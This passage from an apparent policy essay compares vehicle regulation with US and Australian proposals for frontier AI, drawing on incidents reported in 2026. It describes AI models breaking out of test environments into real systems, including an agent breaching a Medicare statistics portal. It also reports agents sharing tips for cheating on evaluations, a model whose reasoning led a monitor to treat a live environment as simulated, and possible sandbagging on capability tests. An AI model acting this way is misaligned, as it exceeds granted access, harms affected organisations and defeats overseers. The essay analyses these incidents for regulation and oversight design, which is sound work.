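| Frontier developer | Anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model's abilities, limits and risks; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly independent audit; register with the government |
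| Very large | Revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI development spending | Give a licensed verification organisation continuing access to records and unredacted documents |

The tiers are numerical triggers like those described earlier. Spending is totaled over 36 months and across affiliated companies, which makes it harder for a developer to stay below a threshold by dividing its business. But a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, could only raise the thresholds, not lower them, so if developers found ways to train equally dangerous models with less computing power, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

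A critical safety incident includes theft of a model's weights, loss of control, or harm from a catastrophic risk. It also includes a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if this happens outside a planned test and shows that catastrophic risk has materially increased. Large developers would also have to report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally. Few American vehicle rules apply this early in a product's development. The crash-reporting order, for instance, applies only on public roads.

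The verification organisations would judge whether a developer has reduced catastrophic risk to an "acceptable" level, defined as a level that the model's expected benefits outweigh. An assessor might have to weigh faster drug research against a small chance of helping someone make a pathogen, and two careful assessors could easily disagree. NHTSA could not use such a test in a vehicle standard. The bill relies instead on the assessors' independence, and a congressional watchdog would review that independence every year.

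Companies that broke the transparency or verification rules could owe up to $1 million per violation per day. A single year-long violation would cost at most $365 million, about 7% of the revenue at which a developer can enter the top tier.

If a verification organisation found an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then restrict or suspend the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a new finding. The developer would normally get a chance to fix the problem first. It could demand a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violating an order would cost up to $10 million a day, and doing so wilfully would be a crime.

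Federal officials could restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk only through these orders. Whether that limit would have prevented the June directive against Anthropic depends on the reasons for the directive, since export controls can serve other purposes. The bill would at least replace some unexplained interventions with written findings that a judge could examine.

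In exchange, the bill would bar states from imposing new duties on developers concerning transparency, auditing or incident reporting for catastrophic risk. Rep. Trahan's office says this provision targets statutes such as those in California, New York and Illinois, so the word "new" evidently does not protect existing laws. States would keep their general laws, their rules on how people use AI, and their protections for children. Their attorneys general could also choose to receive reports and enforce the federal duties.

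The proposal avoids part of the problem that defeated the 2017 vehicle bills because it contains substantive duties of its own. A gap could still open while the Under Secretary writes minimum requirements for safety frameworks and rules for the verification organisations. The deadline for both would be 180 days, and agencies often miss such deadlines.

### The Senate talks and the next Congress

Senators have discussed a broader power over releases, according to a Reuters report relayed in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). The government would be able to block the release of a model it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. Negotiators also wanted a duty of care that would require developers of the most capable models to design them with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks.

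Republican majority leader John Thune was running the talks with Republican Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar. By mid-September they had published no text and had not settled how much power the government would have. They also disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts to test and verify their models. Who runs the tests matters because a power to block unsafe models is of little use to an official who has to rely on the developer's own results.

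The companies want different things from Congress. OpenAI supports a national standard that replaces state laws, and one of its executives, Chris Lehane, has suggested getting large states to pass similar laws first, which Congress could then adopt as the national rule. Anthropic favours compulsory testing and a government power to block dangerous models, but opposes overriding state laws unless the federal law is at least as strong. Google has proposed an industry-backed body, under federal supervision, to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia have reportedly argued against early restrictions on open models.

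The current Congress ends in early January 2027, and any bill it has not passed by then will lapse. The Democrats will take control of the House, so Trahan will be in the majority and can reintroduce the FRONTIER Act with a better chance of a committee hearing and a vote. Democrats may also ask for more in return for agreeing to override state laws, since California and New York, two of the three states concerned, have the strongest reasons to defend rules they have just written.

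A party that controls the House would still need the Senate to pass a bill, and Trump still opposed federal AI legislation at the end of September, according to Duball. Congress would need two-thirds of both chambers to override a veto. If Congress does nothing, the three state laws will remain, and New York's will take effect in the same month as the accord's last two deadlines.

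## How far do the vehicle lessons carry over to frontier AI?

By December 2026, one company had withheld a frontier model from the public because of what it could do, and models from two companies had broken into computer systems that their developers did not own. Officials learned most of what they knew about these events from the developers, which makes some of the signals from the vehicle record harder to use for frontier AI.

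### The Mythos restriction

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public. It gave about 50 industry partners access so that they could strengthen their defences first, according to Just Security's *Too Dangerous to Deploy*. Anthropic's reason was that AI models could now surpass "all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities, as quoted in Digital Watch's *Claude Mythos Preview sets new benchmark for AI capability*. Nolan (2026) reported that the company was concerned the model would make large-scale attacks more likely that year.

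Anthropic restricted its model because of a measured ability, before the public had any chance to misuse it. Uber and Cruise lost permission to drive only after their cars had hurt someone. But Anthropic's restriction was voluntary. If a competitor had built an equally capable model first, US law on frontier AI would not have required the competitor to restrict it, except perhaps by enforcing the competitor's own published framework.

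### Models that entered outside systems

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic began searching its records two days later. It reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents within a day, according to its report *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). It started notifying the affected organisations on 27 July and published its account on 30 July.

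In each case, Anthropic had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a contractor's test environment was connected by mistake. The models got into the real systems of three organisations. In the most serious case, they reached a database containing several hundred rows of production data. The two organisations that Anthropic managed to contact had not noticed the intrusions.

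A further search in August found a fourth incident, from January. In July Anthropic had considered the incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (how well the models' behaviour matches what their developers intend). In September it changed its explanation, concluding that the models had disregarded evidence that the systems were real and had recklessly pursued their tasks. It found no sign that the models had coordinated with each other, tried to evade oversight or pursued goals beyond the assigned task. Its pre-release tests had not shown misalignment this severe.

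The UK AI Security Institute, a government testing body, reported another case on 4 August. Its testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took a series of unauthorised actions, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

In early September, Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI agents had taken over a wiki site and used it as a message board to share tips for cheating on the company's evaluations. OpenAI did not say when it had learned of this, and argued that the industry had no standard for disclosing such incidents. Ten days later it published six more cases under a new disclosure framework (Forlini, 2026, *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*). By mid-October the total was 19. OpenAI rated two of the latest cases "critical", but discovered and disclosed them only months after they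 happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*).

### The Medicare breach and Australia's response

On 19 June, an OpenAI agent researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, and retrieved public and non-public data. The company was using the agent internally, without the usual safeguards. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the agent saw patient records or personal information.

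Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the delay from documents the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by 12 August, 54 days after the breach, after reviewing billions of agent runs. At least 29 days later, on 10 September, OpenAI emailed the responsible agency, Services Australia, at an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Staff found the message a day and a half later. The prime minister's office and the national cyber security officials heard about the breach nine days after the email arrived.

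On 10 November the prime minister, Anthony Albanese, announced a regulator and mandatory standards for all frontier AI companies operating in Australia. Companies would have to allow independent evaluation of their models, maintain security controls throughout development and use, and quickly report incidents to the government, according to Xinhua's *Australia to introduce mandatory safeguards for AI developers* (2026). They would also have to assess risks and keep disclosing their safety frameworks, according to White, in *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review it had ordered after the breach, including a suggested criminal offence for developers that fail to take reasonable steps to prevent a model from doing harm.

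Australia moved from notification to a public plan in two months, but it does not expect to legislate until 2027. In the meantime, the government had no OpenAI permit to suspend, whereas California had been able to suspend Cruise's. When reporters asked Albanese whether the company had avoided charges because it had not technically broken the law, he gave no direct answer, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

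Most of the other changes remained voluntary. White's *OpenAI outlines updated safety measures in response to Australia Medicare portal breach* reports that an OpenAI executive apologised to Australian MPs and described new internal measures. Anthropic agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation organisation, investigate its incidents with wide access to records and staff. Washington issued an instruction in October to report rogue behaviour but announced no power to back it.

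### What the seven signals show

The clearest signal is missing information. OpenAI took weeks to report the Medicare breach after recording it, and both OpenAI and Anthropic discovered incidents months after they happened. Officials also have no good second source for checking the companies' accounts. Bystanders filmed robotaxis passing school buses, but the organisations whose systems Anthropic's models entered had noticed nothing. Officials therefore depend on what developers look for and choose to disclose. These gaps do not prove deliberate concealment of the kind Cruise admitted, and Anthropic reported its first three incidents within a week of finding them.

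OpenAI's models exploited a flaw to escape, while Anthropic's used a connection left open by mistake. But both companies found incidents by searching old records, which means that nobody had stopped the models at the time. When Anthropic recreated one scenario, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models were still willing about 30% of the time. The number of incidents is a poor guide to whether the problem is growing, because disclosures multiplied when companies started searching for cases.

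Exposure is growing quickly compared with the time it takes to write a rule. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, and by September it had tested Mythos 5.1, the successor to Mythos 5. NHTSA's performance standard for vehicles, announced in March, may not bind anyone until about 2030. The damage so far has mostly been repairable, and Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. The case for acting before irreversible harm therefore depends on what the models can do. It is plausible that a model will find flaws faster than their owners can repair them, that attackers will obtain it, and that they will damage an essential service. But giving defenders early access interrupts that sequence, so the outcome is far from certain.

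Experts do not yet agree on how to measure a model's safety. Anthropic says that building tests that represent how a system will behave in use is an open research problem. Without an agreed measure, regulators cannot yet set a general performance standard, though they could set narrower ones.

The last two signals give less support to new rules. Participation in voluntary schemes is high among the leading American developers, five of which had testing agreements with the government by June. The state laws differ but don't clearly conflict. For example, a developer can meet both California's and New York's deadlines for reporting incidents by keeping to the shorter one.

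Together, the signals support a duty to report and to run a safety process. They also support requiring permission before wider use of any capability whose misuse could do lasting damage.

### Where the comparison with vehicles breaks down

A regulator can divide vehicle crashes by miles driven, but AI models have no agreed unit of exposure. Anthropic's first search found six runs with break-ins among 141,006, or about one in 23,500. Its later search covered roughly 481 million transcripts and counted seven such runs, or about one in 69 million. The second rate is about 3,000 times lower, but this doesn't mean the models were that much safer, because most of the added transcripts probably gave the model little opportunity to break into anything. The lesson about rates still applies if the regulator chooses one risk and counts the occasions on which it could have occurred, such as runs in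 which a model could reach outside systems.

Driving is a bounded task that people do in large numbers, which gives regulators a human benchmark. No single benchmark could cover a model that writes software, gives medical advice and operates other programs. Regulators could still compare models with people on some uses. For instance, they could measure whether models enter systems outside their assignment more often than professional security testers do, but the result would not show anything about the same model's medical advice.

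In several of the main incidents, the model was running in a test or in internal use at the developer. A reporting rule that applied only after public release would have missed the Medicare breach and Anthropic's test incidents. The duty to report carries over from vehicles, but for frontier AI it has to start before public release.

Some AI models are easier to recall than cars. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can withdraw it from everyone at once, while Tesla took more than a year to update almost all the cars in its Autopilot recall. Developers can't withdraw copies of open models that others have downloaded, so a regulator needs to examine these models before publication, as type approval does with vehicles.

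Regulators can't measure the risk of rare catastrophes by counting them. By the formula for death-free miles, it would take about 300 years without a disaster to show, with 95% confidence, that the yearly chance of one is below 1%. Models would change completely many times over that period, and even one disaster might be unacceptable. Regulators can instead require a safety case and study lesser failures that could lead to a disaster, much as Germany's record-keeping duty covers near-accidents. A break-in that does little damage, like the one in Australia, is one such failure.

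### Should results or risks govern?

Adam Thierer and Kevin Frazier draw a different lesson from driverless cars in the R Street Institute's *What the driverless car debate can teach us about AI*. They argue that people died because Congress failed to pass the automated vehicle bills of 2017, and that the same caution now threatens AI. "Real-world results, not speculative fears, must dictate governance," they write. They want Congress to stop states from regulating how companies train, evaluate and launch leading models.

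They are right that delay harms people, and that those who would have benefited are hard to identify. Withholding Mythos also hurt defenders outside the chosen group, who could not use it. But their opening figure of more than 278,000 traffic deaths from 2018 to 2024 includes every road death in the period, as they partly concede. At the human crash rate in Teoh and colleagues' study, even a fleet that drove a hundred times as far as Waymo's cars did could have prevented only about 110 fatal crashes. Federal law already allowed driverless vehicles of conventional design, so the bills' failure did not keep all driverless vehicles off the road.

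The results that Thierer and Frazier cite for driverless cars exist partly because a binding order required companies to report crashes. Their principle of governing by results, applied consistently, would support a similar duty for AI developers, since nobody can govern by results that only the developer sees. The principle is less helpful for a harm that could be both sudden and irreversible. Thierer and Frazier also describe many of the more than 1,500 pending AI proposals as contradictory, but they give no example of two that a company could not obey together.

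Governor Newsom commissioned *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) in September 2024, the month he vetoed S.B. 1047. The report counts modelling, simulation, adversarial testing and historical comparison as evidence alongside observed harm, because the science of AI evaluation is still immature. It recommends transparency, third-party assessment, whistleblower protection and a system for reporting adverse events, but takes no position on any particular bill.

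The report describes its approach as "trust but verify", the phrase American carmakers use for self-certification. Regulators can get a car to check from a dealer's lot, but to verify a model that exists only inside a company, they would need a legal right to see the model and its records. A weakness of defining evidence broadly is that a simulation's assumptions can make almost any risk look serious. Officials should publish those assumptions and say what result would change their minds.

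Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell go further in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025). They warn that too high a standard of proof leads governments to neglect some risks, and that the tobacco and fossil fuel industries used calls for more evidence to delay regulation. They think the first aim of AI regulation should be to produce the missing evidence. The incidents of 2026 support this view, because developers held the records and learned of several incidents only when they decided to search. The argument is much stronger for duties to report and keep records than for restrictions on what models may do, because a shortage of evidence is a reason to investigate a model but does not show that it is dangerous.

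*From Principles to Rules* (Schuett et al., 2024) recommends starting with high-level principles, such as a duty to develop and deploy models safely, and adding specific rules as knowledge improves. Specific rules are easier to enforce but can become outdated and encourage box-ticking. The UN vehicle forum did something similar when it relied on safety cases because nobody could yet define a general test of safe driving. Principles demand more of the regulator, which has to judge whether each company's methods are good enough, so the paper calls for governments to build up expertise urgently. Australia's computing society raised the same issue when it asked where the new regulator would find qualified people.

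Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar and economist, starts with a more basic step, registration, which Hadfield sees as legal infrastructure that other rules depend on. With Tim O'Reilly and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, who later co-led the California report, Hadfield proposed a government register in *It's Time to Create a National Registry for Large AI Models* (2023). Developers would have to tell the government about their large models, so officials could see what exists before deciding what to require. Vehicle regulators already have this kind of information. NHTSA knew which companies to name in its crash-reporting order, and every car on the road has a number plate. A register would not make a model safer, and it could miss developers who work in secret or copy published weights. But without one, a regulator might not know whom to ask for a report.

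### Capability thresholds as triggers

Most frontier AI laws use the amount of computing used to train a model as a trigger. Developers know this number early and auditors can check it, but it is only a rough guide to what the model can do. A capability threshold instead imposes a duty when a model can do something specified in advance, such as completing exercises that otherwise only expert attackers complete.

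Anthropic's decision on Mythos shows how such a trigger could work. But in later incidents, Anthropic's models broke into real systems during tests of their hacking ability. Developers run such tests without the usual safeguards to learn what the underlying model can do. A law that required more testing but not secure test environments could therefore cause some of the harm it was meant to prevent.

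Developers also have a reason to test half-heartedly if a high score brings new duties. A low score may mean only that the tester did not find the best way to use the model. Independent testers should therefore be able to repeat the test with full access to the model, and the law should penalise a developer that deliberately makes a model underperform in testing.

Officials could combine the two triggers. A computing threshold would determine which models developers must register and test securely, and the test result would determine whether stricter duties apply. Officials would need to revise both thresholds, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend letting them replace the metric too. Thresholds can become too low as well as too high, because restricting a model protects the public much less once anyone can download another with the same ability.

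### A worked sequence for one risk

Suppose a government wanted to address the risk that a model enters outside computer systems without permission while its developer is testing it or using it internally. It could announce the following sequence in advance. The numbers are illustrative.

| Step | Condition for starting | What the developer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting duty | Developers discover or disclose break-ins months late | Report each break-in within 72 hours of discovering it, and keep the records |
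| Process duty | Two developers report the same weakness within a year, or a failure returns after a fix | Check that tests are isolated, monitor models as they run, and hold contractors to the same rules |
| Measured standard | Independent laboratories get the same results from the same safeguards, and those results predict real incidents | Detect at least 95% of simulated break-ins within a set time |

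The first condition was met in 2026. If a 72-hour deadline had applied to the Medicare breach, OpenAI would have had to report it by 15 August, 26 days before it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before the breach was noticed, so each report should also give the date of the break-in. The regulator could then publish how long each company takes to notice one. Developers would also report how many runs could have reached outside systems, so that the rate of break-ins could be calculated.

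The reporting duty should apply however small the damage, because a threshold of many deaths or a billion dollars in damage would exclude every incident described here. Developers could report facts first and causes later, since even Anthropic's careful first explanation changed within weeks. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) recommends that developers keep activity logs, system documentation and information about the tools an agent uses, and make them available to investigators. Governments must also give companies a place to send urgent reports, so that these do not go unread in a public inbox.

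The second condition has arguably been met too, because neither company had monitoring that stopped the models at the time. Anthropic has already listed much of what a process duty could require. It said that checking every internet connection before the tests and watching the logs in real time would have helped reveal the problem sooner. All four of its incidents involved environments built by one contractor, so a duty that covered only the developer's own systems would have missed the main weakness.

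The third step would test the company's safeguards instead of trying to measure the model's character. An independent tester would plant harmless imitations of a break-in and record how many the company detected. If the company caught 59 out of 59, the tester could be 95% confident that it would catch at least 95% of similar cases. If it missed one, the tester would need 93 cases in total to reach the same conclusion. The tester can create these cases in an afternoon, whereas crash data for a fleet of cars accumulates only as crashes happen.

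A company could score well on planted cases and still miss a real one if the planted cases are not similar enough to real incidents. Anthropic found that one of its new types of monitor would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's reasoning led the monitor to treat the environment as simulated. Testers would need to keep the cases secret and add new ones from the incident reports. The standard should not be adopted until there is evidence that companies with better scores also have fewer undetected break-ins.

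This sequence suits risks whose first cases do limited damage. If a secure test showed that a model could disable essential services, the regulator should require permission before wider use, without waiting for any break-ins. It should also require permission before a developer publishes the weights of such a model, because no later step could control the copies.
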